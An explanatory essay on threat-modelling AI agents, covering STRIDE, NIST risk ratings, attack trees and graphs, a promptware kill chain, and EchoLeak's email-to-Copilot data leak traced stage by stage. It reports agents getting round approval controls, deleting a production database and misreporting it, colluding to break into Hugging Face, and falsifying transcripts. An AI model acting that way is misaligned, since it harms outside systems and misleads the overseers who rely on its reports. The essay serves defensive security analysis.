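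One reply to these criticisms is that they concern how attacks happen, while STRIDE's categories mostly describe what an attack does to a system. The stranger's message to the email assistant is spoofing, because the stranger's text passes for the user's request. It is also elevation of privilege, because the stranger uses the assistant's access, and it ends in information disclosure. An analyst who misses this attack has probably left the arrow from the stranger to the model off the system map, and adding a category to STRIDE won't fix that. The UK's Government Cyber Unit still sorts all 14 events in its example threat model by STRIDE.

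This reply seems right for harms that an attacker causes, but it doesn't show that the categories help analysts think of attacks beforehand. Almost any attack fits one of the categories once somebody has described it. An analyst with a conventional background who is asked how someone could tamper with the assistant's memory will probably think of a stolen database password, and may never think of a politely worded email. A catalogue is more helpful for finding such attacks, and the categories are then useful for checking what the catalogue left out.

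The more serious gap in STRIDE concerns mistakes. If the assistant books a medical appointment for the wrong date, it has changed a calendar it was authorised to change, so this isn't tampering in CSA's sense. Microsoft's post gives other examples, such as users who trust wrong output or use it for a purpose its designers never intended. It also lists users' trust among the assets to protect. Stretching "tampering" to include a wrong summary that somebody believed would make the category too broad to help identify threats. It seems better to keep STRIDE for attacks and go through the map again for mistakes, perhaps using GovTech's failure modes as prompts.

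### How much analysts miss

Nobody can say what share of the threats to a real system a list contains, because that would require knowing every threat, but researchers can compare the list with one prepared by experts. Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen did this in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), with 57 computer science students in the final year of a master's degree. Using STRIDE, the students produced slightly under two valid threats per hour. About four in five of the threats they listed were correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of those on the experts' list.

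Experienced analysts might do better than students. But the reference analysis can't include threats that the experts also missed, so the true share of omissions may be higher. Readers of a threat model can usually trust the threats it lists, but they can't tell much from the length of the list about what is missing.

In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Rock Stevens and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to 25 professionals at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Thirty days later, 20 of them were using it regularly in their work. After 120 days, defences that participants had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and the city had dealt with vulnerabilities in three public-facing servers. The study had no comparison group, so some of the defences might have appeared anyway, and it didn't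 measure how many threats the participants missed. Neither study involved AI agents.

Language models might be able to fill some of the gaps, since they can readily go through 56 questions. ASTRIDE is an attempt to automate the whole job. Several image-reading models each examine a diagram of an agent and list threats, and another model merges the lists. Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 annotated diagrams, using two thirds to train the image-reading models and dividing the rest equally between validation and testing.

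In the paper's sample outputs, one model found only a prompt injection threat before training. After training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested mitigations for them. Bandara and colleagues conclude that their platform significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report no accuracy score and no comparison with human analysts. Their main measurements are training curves, which they say show signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its training examples.

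The samples show that the models learned to use the new category, but this is weak evidence that they can find threats, because the training diagrams had labels from that category. Even a high score on the test diagrams would mostly measure agreement with the program that generated them. A more informative test would use diagrams of real agents and a reference list from independent experts, as in the 2015 study, and would report both the threats the models missed and those they made up.

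### When nobody has attacked the agent

Most of the threats so far start with an attacker or an innocent error. An agent that seems to deliberately work around its limits without being told to is harder to classify. NIST classifies threat sources as adversarial, accidental, structural or environmental. A mistake in everyday work is accidental, failing equipment or software is structural, and a natural disaster or a power cut is environmental.

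An email assistant that picks the wrong recipient fits NIST's structural category of threat source reasonably well. The category fits less well when an approval screen blocks a message and the assistant finishes its task by putting the same text in a calendar invitation to the recipient. Nobody attacked the assistant, so the source isn't adversarial in NIST's sense, but the assistant looked for another route after the first was blocked, which a structural source such as a worn-out disk doesn't do.

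How an assessor classifies an AI assistant affects the assessment, because NIST has assessors rate adversarial threat sources by their capability, intent and targeting, and the other three kinds by the range of their effects. An assessor who classifies the assistant as a structural failure may never consider what it is capable of. A threat source need not intend harm, as a storm shows, so the assistant can be one even if a language model has no intentions and "adversary" is the wrong word for it. For the owner, the practical question is whether the assistant adapts when a control blocks it, which the owner can observe without settling what, if anything, the model wants.

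The catalogues handle this case inconsistently. In OWASP's main table, the entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". Later in the same document, OWASP says the behaviour can occur when attackers exploit prompt injection. A separate entry on rogue agents covers malicious or compromised agents in multi-agent systems. The corresponding entry in the Top 10 is also called "rogue agents", and Sotiropoulos applies it to agents that are either misaligned or compromised. The Singaporean addendum on agents uses the term "rogue actions", which at least describes what the agent does and leaves the cause open.

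Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is an incident on the coding platform Replit. In his account, which includes no attacker, an agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP mentions a weaker example, a military simulation in which a drone reportedly treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle. The US Air Force colonel who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

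GovTech's division is clearer because Khoo and colleagues put misalignment under agent failure, with poor performance and unreliability, and keep external manipulation separate. An analyst can then record that an agent did something harmful without implying that an outsider manipulated it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Until then, one could regard an agent attacking someone on its own initiative as something seen only in laboratory experiments. The two detailed public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked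 on its investigation.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to break into test software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

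Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score without solving the task. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their attempts to look up solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain.

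Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no authorisation to harm a real system, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead and a deadline. The other agent's message worked much like a prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote it.

Both accounts have limits. METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions except where noted. Some of the counts could therefore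 be wrong. But in both accounts, the agents started the attack without a human directing them, even though it would have been easier for OpenAI to blame an outside attacker.

For Hugging Face, the intruders were adversaries in every way that matters to a defender, because they were capable and persistent and had chosen a target. For OpenAI, the same event originated in its own system, with human error contributing. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observations were.

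STRIDE-LM's categories fit well with what the agents did. They used other people's credentials, gained privileges, moved from one system to another, took private data and tampered with records of their own actions. An analyst with a good map of the test environment could have listed most of these events in advance, though probably with a human hacker in mind. GovTech's rule of keeping only risks with published support might have excluded an entry about hundreds of isolated test agents working together against another company.

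As the incident shows, an agent can start a serious threat event when nobody has attacked it, so a threat model that covers only attackers and accidents is incomplete. This does not mean that an ordinary email assistant is likely to attack anybody, because these agents had instructions to hack something and were using unusually large amounts of computation with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

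### One threat model or two

There is a reasonable case for keeping security and alignment as separate fields, rather than having the security team take over the whole subject. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, have their own methods and threat models.

The main argument for a single threat model is that real incidents can involve both safety and security problems. The agent that resumed its attack after another agent told it to go ahead was both misaligned and manipulated, and two teams with separate threat lists could each have assumed that the other was covering it. Many controls also limit harm whatever its cause. Requiring approval before the email assistant sends anything to a new address, for example, limits the harm from both a stranger's planted instructions and the model's own bad plan. Khoo and colleagues keep safety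 and security hazards in one register. They also describe AI control, a line of research that uses monitoring and human oversight to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned. It closely resembles security engineering in which the model is treated as a possible threat.

The argument for separating the two causes is that they call for different remedies. If a stranger manipulated the assistant, the company needs to find out how the message got in and close the route. If the model came up with the plan itself, the remedy may lie in its training. After the break-in, OpenAI began expanding its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. A company that rents its model can't do this, and its security staff may not be able to judge whether the provider has done it well. Putting both causes under a label such as "rogue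 agents" makes it harder to see which remedy applies.

A combined list could also serve one field badly. A security team can't rate a description of some future catastrophe alongside an unpatched server. But a busy team is perhaps more likely to make the opposite mistake and reduce misalignment to one vague line near the bottom of the table.

Analysts in the two fields can also trust different evidence. The agent's log and its explanation of what it did are useful evidence when the threat is an outsider, but both may be wrong when the agent is the suspect, as METR found with the falsified transcripts. An analyst who has gone through the map with an outsider in mind therefore needs to go through it again with the model as the source of the threat. Some components will look different the second time, such as a log that the assistant itself can write to, which may have seemed harmless before.

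For most owners, the sensible compromise is to keep a single list of events, record the possible sources of each, and have different people investigate the causes. The email assistant's list would contain one entry for private mail reaching an outside address, with a stranger, a careless user and the model itself as possible sources. All three have the same impact, but each needs its own estimate of likelihood, and the company would look for the evidence in different places.

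## Linking threat events into an attack sequence

After listing the threats, the analyst links them into attack sequences. CSA calls this attack modelling, the last of the four steps in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Modelling*.

Putting threat events in order shows what must be true before each one can happen. For example, a stranger can get the email assistant to forward the user's contracts only if the assistant reads the stranger's message, can open old correspondence during the same task, and can write to a new address without approval. The owner can check each of these preconditions, and removing any one of them stops this attack.

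A sequence also ends at a named asset. The severity of a stranger's text reaching the model is hard to judge without knowing what the model can access. If the assistant could read only the calendar, the same event would be much less serious.

### Singapore's attack table

CSA records each attack sequence as a row in a table, with columns for the point of entry, the threat actors, the sequence of attack, a description of the threat event and examples. The sequence column lists numbers that refer to points on the data-flow diagram, so "10, 11, 7, 8, 9" describes a route through the diagram. In CSA's walk-through, a star at the end of the sequence means that the attack reaches the system's most important asset, its "crown jewel".

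The sample web application's crown jewel is a database behind a web server and an application server. In the main example, an attacker gets in from the internet through the web application, runs malicious code and logs in, perhaps as an administrator. The attacker then steals more credentials, moves from server to server and copies data out of the database. Other rows begin with malware emailed to an office workstation, or with an insider.

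Six of the table's 11 rows end with the same two points, both at the database. A control there could affect both outsiders and insiders, while a better filter on the web server would not affect insiders. An owner could easily miss this in a list of threats sorted by component.

For agents, the threat actor column would need to cover every kind of threat source. In the web example it contains only criminals, organised attack groups and insiders.

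### Four notations

CSA suggests using either the kill chain or ATT&CK to work out the sequence of threat events. Attack trees and attack graphs are also common. Each of these four methods leaves something out.

| Notation | What it records | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | One ordered path | Working out how far an attack has got | Alternative routes |
| ATT&CK tactics | The purpose of each step | Finding missing steps and comparing attacks | How one step leads to another |
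| Attack tree | Alternative and joint steps towards one goal | Seeing whether a block stops the attacker or only diverts them | Usually, the order of joint steps |
| Attack graph | Paths across connected components | Systems with too many connections to trace by hand | Whatever its facts and rules omit |

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) introduced Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which has seven phases. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponisation), sends it (delivery) and gets its code to run (exploitation). The code installs lasting access (installation) and opens a channel for remote control (command and control), and the attacker can then steal or damage something (actions on objectives). If defenders detect an intrusion at the command and control phase, they know the five earlier phases have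 succeeded and can try to reconstruct them.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker has to complete every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. They were describing intruders who plant software on a computer and then operate it by hand. The stranger who writes to the email assistant can skip installation and remote control, because the assistant already has the access the stranger wants. A defence against either phase wouldn't affect this attack.

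The enterprise version of ATT&CK had 12 tactics and 266 techniques when CSA wrote its guide in early 2021. The tactics don't have to occur in ATT&CK's order. In CSA's web example, the attacker gains higher privileges before securing a lasting foothold, although ATT&CK lists these the other way round. An analyst can use the tactics to check a draft sequence. For instance, a sequence that goes straight from entry to stolen data probably lacks the step in which the attacker locates the data.

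Attack trees show alternative ways to carry out an attack. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Blocking one of these methods leaves the others available. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, however, the burglar must both get the owner to say it and be listening at the time, so blocking either step defeats that method. The kill chain idea that one defence is enough therefore holds only for steps the attacker can't replace.

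Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree included much easier ways to read somebody's mail than breaking the encryption, such as recording what they type. Users worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but a longer key would strengthen a part of the system that a sensible attacker would avoid. The finished tree can become a branch in the tree for any larger system that uses PGP. Schneier recommends passing a draft to other people, possibly over several months, and concedes that everyone may still miss an attack.

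*Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 conference talk by the security architect Christian Schneider, presents attack trees for AI agents. In one, the attacker wants to make an unauthorised account change in a customer service system with four agents. The agent that talks to customers must take in the attacker's message and pass it on, the agent that can change accounts must act on it, and the supervising agent must accept the exchange as legitimate. The attack needs all of these steps, though most can be achieved in more than one way. Preventing the account agent from acting on forwarded instructions would therefore stop the attack however the message got in.

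Schneider also suggests finding goals for such trees by treating every agent as an adversary. The analyst considers both an agent that has gone rogue and one that an outsider has turned against its user. The same tree can include mistakes if its top node describes a harm, such as private mail reaching an outside address, and each possible source of that harm has its own branch.

### Attack graphs for connected agents

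An attack tree becomes awkward when several attacks share steps or when one foothold leads to several goals. An attack graph records each condition once, such as "the attacker can influence the research agent", and connects it to whatever follows from it. Software can draw the graph if it has enough facts about the system and enough rules about attacks.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) links threat events in applications made of several agents by extending MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs for computer networks. The analyst describes which agent takes the user's input, which agents exchange data and which use the internet, along with known weaknesses in the underlying models and any missing safeguards. MulVAL then applies rules to these facts. One rule marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input, its model has a relevant weakness and it lacks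 input sanitisation. Another marks the next agent in line as vulnerable if that agent has a further weakness and internet access.

The weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues started because they found no standard catalogue of them for language models. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, which the team drew from three papers and its own attacks.

The ATAG paper tests its method on two applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The first plans trips with three agents that work in sequence. One extracts the user's wishes, the next researches the destination and the last writes the itinerary. In the staged attack, somebody adds an instruction to the travel request that causes the research agent to visit a malicious website, and the itinerary then sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The attack graph is a single line through the three agents,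 starting with the missing input check on the first. The paper doesn't explain how an outsider would alter another person's request, a precondition that the application's owner would want to examine.

In the other application, an orchestrating agent delegates work to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer email. The attacker first sends messages that lead the system to reveal its own instructions, then uses that knowledge to obtain information about other mail in the inbox. These two leaks are the harmful outcomes in this graph. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that small weaknesses can combine into serious attacks, that an attack passes from one agent to the next when agents are arranged in a row, and that an attacker may have several possible goals in a hierarchy.

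The ATAG paper also concludes that ATAG captured every attack path it demonstrated. The result is less impressive because the rules were written to describe those attacks. One rule makes the leak of private mail depend on an earlier leak of instructions, as happened in the staged attack. An attacker who guessed correctly how the system works could skip the first leak, and a program that relied on this rule would miss that shorter route.

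The tests show that MulVAL's language can express attacks on connected agents, but not that ATAG finds attacks its authors hadn't thought of. Testing that would require someone else to attack a system after the rules were fixed. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work, although paths are hardest to draw by hand in those systems.

### A kill chain for attacks on language models

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the kill chain for language models. They argue that people now use "prompt injection" for whole attacks in which the injection is only the first step. They use "promptware" for prompts that work like malicious software by misusing an application's permissions and tools.

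They applied their seven stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The cases involve products such as Bing Chat, Slack, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. The right-hand column below shows the number of cases in which they identified each stage.

| Stage | Meaning in an attack on a language-model system | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions reach the model | 36 |
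| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its operator's rules should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions lead the model to explore its data and tools | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in memory or stored material | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the system new instructions over time | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
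| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

The order differs from Lockheed Martin's because a conventional intruder studies the target before getting in, whereas here the model can explore it after the instructions arrive. Brodt and colleagues also describe dependencies between stages. For example, command and control needs persistence, because the attacker can't keep directing a system that doesn't retain the instructions.

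The model fits the cases only loosely in several places. No case has more than five stages, and 14 have only two or three. Brodt and colleagues say attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the model as an aid to structured thinking. That is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with a chain, because even a perfect defence against reconnaissance won't stop an attack that can skip that stage.

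The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. The number of attacks with four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the stage-by-stage results. Of those 22, 15 date from 2025 or later. The differences are too small to affect the overall finding.

Brodt and colleagues see a clear trend towards longer attacks. None of their three cases from 2023 has more than three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 do. Products have gained memory and tools since 2023, which makes longer attacks possible. But these are prominent cases, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the last demonstration. The trend is therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do.

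### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data from it by sending the employee one email. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public learned about the flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

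Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the EchoLeak attack from public information, without reproducing it. The attacker can send email to the organisation but has no account there and can't query Copilot. People call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything. The attack still requires the employee to use Copilot in the ordinary way and Copilot to retrieve the email while preparing an answer.

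| Stage | Boundary crossed | What happened to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives with instructions for Copilot | From an outside sender into material Copilot can read | A classifier for prompt injection failed to recognise it |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question | From untrusted mail into the same context as internal files | Copilot had no firm separation between the two |
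| The model puts internal data into an external link | From internal files into the answer | A filter for external links failed to remove it |
| The employee's software tries to load the linked content | From the employee's screen to the network | A browser policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker |
| An approved Microsoft service relays the request | From a trusted service to the attacker's server | The policy allowed the request because it trusted that service |

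After the third stage, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click the link, but the last two stages removed that requirement. The email also led Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee had no obvious reason to suspect an outsider was involved.

Brodt and colleagues assign four stages to the same attack: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. Persistence here means that the email stays in the mailbox until a question causes Copilot to retrieve it. They classify Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved material as privilege escalation, which is a stretch, since they define that stage as jailbreaking, or getting a model past its safety limits.

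Their version also groups the link, the automatic loading and the relay into one stage, actions on objective. An owner who used only the kill chain would see one place to stop the data from leaving, instead of the three in Reddy and Gujral's account. The kill chain makes it easier to compare EchoLeak with other attacks, but the detailed sequence is more useful for defending Copilot.

### Whether component reviews miss such attacks

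Schneider uses EchoLeak to argue that an analyst who reviews components one at a time will miss attacks that move through permitted steps. He says in the slides for his talk that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), he imagines a STRIDE review of an assistant like Copilot. The mailbox has authenticated access, the software filters retrieved documents, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and every tool has a permission check. Each component passes the review, but the attack still succeeds.

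Reddy and Gujral's account doesn't support a claim that strong, because each of the three safeguards failed at its own job. The injection classifier missed an injection, the link filter missed a link, and the browser policy allowed a service that could relay data to an outsider. A reviewer who tested the link filter thoroughly could have found its gap without knowing anything about the email. Schneider's review is also hypothetical, and neither account describes how Microsoft reviewed Copilot.

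Copilot was supposed to retrieve relevant email, so that step was not a malfunction. The danger came from combining an outsider's text with internal files. That combination also determined how much the other flaws mattered. A filter that lets one external link through has a minor defect in a chatbot with no private data, but in Copilot the same defect created a way for company files to leak. A component review could have found the defect and still given it a low priority for repair.

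EchoLeak therefore supports the claim that attack sequences help people judge flaws more strongly than the claim that only sequences reveal them. Even the first claim rests on one case, which everyone analysed after the flaws were known. A fairer test would be to give two groups of reviewers the design of an unfamiliar agent, have one group examine it component by component and the other trace attack paths, and compare what they find.

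Schneider recommends keeping STRIDE for individual components and adding walkthroughs of the whole system. The analyst picks an entry point, such as a document the agent will summarise, and traces its possible effects through planning, tools, memory and other agents. The analyst then builds attack trees for only the most worrying paths. This seems sensible, because building a full tree for every entry point would take a long time and most of the trees would never affect a decision.

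### Yesterday's attacks

One objection to attack sequences is that analysts copy them from published incidents and so prepare for attacks that no longer work. For example, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before it was made public, so a threat model that contains only that attack's exact steps offers no protection.

The sequence of stages in an attack tends to stay relevant longer than the details. In August 2024, a researcher published an attack in which a malicious email led the same Microsoft product to leak a login code. Brodt and colleagues assign it the same four stages as EchoLeak, so an analyst who had written down those stages would have had the outline of EchoLeak five months before Aim Security found it. The same stages appear again in a December 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, which could begin with a shared document or a calendar invitation. The attacks match partly because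 the categories are broad, and very different attacks can all count as "initial access" followed by "persistence".

Hutchins and colleagues made a similar argument about conventional intruders, who can afford their attacks only if they reuse tools. They describe three attempts by one group over seven months. While blocking the delivery in December, the defenders discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the attackers got past the earlier defences by changing their delivery method, but they reused the exploit. By June, the defenders had protection at most phases. They had at least one defence in place for each attempt, even though the attackers kept changing part of their method.

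This argument is weaker for agents because an attacker can reword a message with almost no effort, and defenders who learn to recognise one malicious email may not recognise the next. An attack sequence should stay useful for longer if it is built on conditions that change much more slowly, such as who can write to the mailbox and where the assistant's output can go.

The objection holds for new kinds of step. None of the 2023 cases in Brodt and colleagues' collection involves persistence or lateral movement. An owner who relied on those cases would have had no reason to consider instructions that persist in an assistant's memory, an attack researchers demonstrated against ChatGPT in September 2024.

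### Agents that choose their own path

The other objection is that agents at autonomy level 3 choose each step as they go, and have so many possible paths that a sequence written in advance may describe something they will never do. Schneider's slides list autonomy and non-determinism (the same input can produce different behaviour) among the properties that break an analyst's assumptions.

A sequence can specify the conditions an attack needs rather than every tool call. EchoLeak could work with many different questions from the employee, provided that Copilot retrieved the email and had something sensitive to leak. One sequence that states those two conditions covers every conversation that meets them.

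Attack graphs can be kept small in the same way. Some older kinds represent every possible state of the system, so 20 yes-or-no conditions can produce more than a million (2<sup>20</sup>) states. Gandhi and colleagues use a kind that has one node for each condition and rules to connect them, so the same 20 conditions need only 20 nodes. The graph can still contain many paths, but nobody has to draw each one separately.

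A simpler check is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Schneider recommends checking every type of agent session for it. Copilot had all three, and an analyst could have established that without predicting how an attacker would connect them. The check covers only data theft, so it wouldn't flag an agent that a stranger could persuade to delete records.

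These methods still depend on how broadly the analyst words the conditions. The condition "the assistant uses its send tool" would not cover an assistant that puts confidential text in a calendar invitation, but "text reaches an outside person" would. Conditions that describe effects are harder for an inventive agent to get around.

The middle of a sequence may still be impossible to predict. In the one case of reconnaissance that Brodt and colleagues found, the attacker's instructions led the model to examine its surroundings and work out what to do next. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found much of their route without instructions from an attacker. For systems like these, an analyst can usually identify where untrusted text enters and which assets must not leave the system or change, and mark the steps between them as unknown.

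## Rating the risk of an attack sequence

Once the attack sequences are written down, the owner can rate the likelihood and impact of each. Impact tends to be easier to estimate, because the owner knows roughly what the contracts in the mailbox are worth. Most of the problems with published ratings of agents come from the likelihood estimates.

### NIST's procedure

NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, the 2012 guide to risk assessment, has the assessor rate separately how likely an attack is to be attempted and how likely an attempt is to cause harm. The first rating depends on the attacker's capability, intent and targeting, and the second depends on the system's weaknesses and controls. One table combines these ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with impact to give the risk. Each scale has five grades, from very low to very high.

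Suppose the email assistant's owner thinks a stranger is moderately likely to send a message with planted instructions this year, and that such a message is highly likely to do harm. Under NIST's tables, the overall likelihood is moderate. If losing the contracts would have a high impact, the risk is also moderate. An approval step that works well might reduce the likelihood of harm to low, which would make the risk low.

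NIST's sample scale rates the likelihood of accidents by how often they occur. An error that occurs between 10 and 100 times a year has a high likelihood, and one that occurs more often has a very high likelihood. An assistant that sends 50,000 messages a year and picks the wrong recipient once in every 1,000 would make that mistake 50 times a year, so the mistake would be rated high likelihood despite the low error rate.

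NIST offers its tables as examples and lists other ways to combine the two likelihoods, such as taking the larger, the smaller or a weighted average. For the stranger's message, taking the larger would make both the overall likelihood and the risk high. Two assessors can therefore agree on every input and still publish different ratings, which is why NIST tells organisations to state their rule. NIST explains in a footnote that "likelihood" here means a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical probability.

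The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* identifies a logical error in the likelihood table. The table rates harm as highly likely when an attack is moderately likely and almost certain to do harm if it occurs. But harm can't be more likely than the attack that causes it. The error affects seven of the table's 25 cells. The institute promotes a competing method, but its objection is correct. NIST's footnote doesn't resolve the problem, because a scale that runs from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" still shouldn't rate harm as more likely than the attack. The error inflates the ratings of attacks that are rarely attempted but nearly always work. An owner who believes any well-written message will fool the model should use a corrected table.

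### What raises the risk of an agent

NIST wrote its guide before people needed to rate the risk of AI agents. IMDA lists factors that affect the impact or likelihood of harm from an agent, and gives a pair of contrasting examples for most of them.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
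| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing a database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Access to external systems | Both | Internal sources that trusted staff maintain | The open web and other companies' services |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
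| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing the action points in a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor that reveals little about its agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

External access counts towards both likelihood and impact, because untrusted text coming in makes an attack more likely and a route for data to leave makes the result worse. The email assistant has both kinds of access. It also scores badly on reversibility, because nobody can recall a contract once it has been emailed to a stranger.

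IMDA gives no scale for these factors and no rule for combining them. Its likelihood factors cover how easily an agent could go wrong but not how many people would want to make it go wrong. To assess that, an owner needs NIST's questions about intent and targeting.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a way to rate risk without using likelihood. Dayos, a Singaporean automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The remaining 10% are high-severity changes that are hard to reverse, such as production deployments.

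This is quick and avoids guessing at probabilities, but reversibility can be misleading when there is an attacker. Dayos can undo a password reset, but if the agent reset the password for an impostor, undoing it won't retrieve whatever the impostor has read. A tier based on the action alone leaves out this loss, which an attack sequence that continues to the final harm would include.

### The arithmetic of an attack tree

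An assessor who has probabilities instead of grades can use an attack tree to combine them. When an attack needs several independent steps, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. When any one of several independent alternatives is enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − ∏(1 − p), or one minus the chance that they all fail.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a stranger's message has a 0.5 chance of getting the assistant to follow its instructions, the assistant then has a 0.4 chance of finding a confidential contract, and the user has a 0.2 chance of approving the outgoing message. The attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the stranger could also get the contract out through a calendar invitation, with a 0.1 chance of success, the probability that at least one route works is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.14.

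Repeated attempts are alternatives too. With 25 independent messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96<sup>25</sup>, or about 0.64. A control that halves the success rate of one attempt reduces the risk from repeated attempts by less than half. For example, if the company trained users to approve half as many bad messages, the chance of success would fall from 0.04 to 0.02 for one message, but only from 0.64 to 0.40 for 25 messages.

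Independence is a strong assumption, because a message that misleads the model may also lead it to describe the outgoing email misleadingly. The user would then be more likely to approve the email when the earlier steps of the attack have succeeded. The assessor can allow for this by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Without any information about how the steps are related, the assessor can conclude from the three probabilities above only that the attack succeeds between 0% and 20% of the time, and the upper limit is five times the result of multiplying them.

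Dependence can also work against the attacker. If the assistant always reacts the same way to a given message, sending it 25 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

### MATRA and the booking platform

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these pieces into a method for rating agents. The assessor draws a data-flow diagram, lists the assets, and asks the owner to rate the harm from losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Each serious outcome then becomes the top of an attack tree, which branches into the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving them, and the routes available in this system.

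For each route, the assessor grades the attacker's skill against the skill required, then grades how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table turns these two grades into a likelihood. The assessor keeps the highest likelihood within an objective, because an attacker will take the easiest route, and the lowest across objectives that must all succeed. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, so multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

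Taking the lowest grade for steps that must all succeed is pessimistic compared with the probability rules, because it corresponds to the largest value their joint probability could have. Taking the highest grade among alternative routes is optimistic, because several moderate routes together are more dangerous than any one of them. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and recommend looking at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

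MATRA was applied to a hypothetical deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A developer who runs an online booking platform instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' email. The agent can run commands, browse the web and change the live customer database. Its sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, is off by default.

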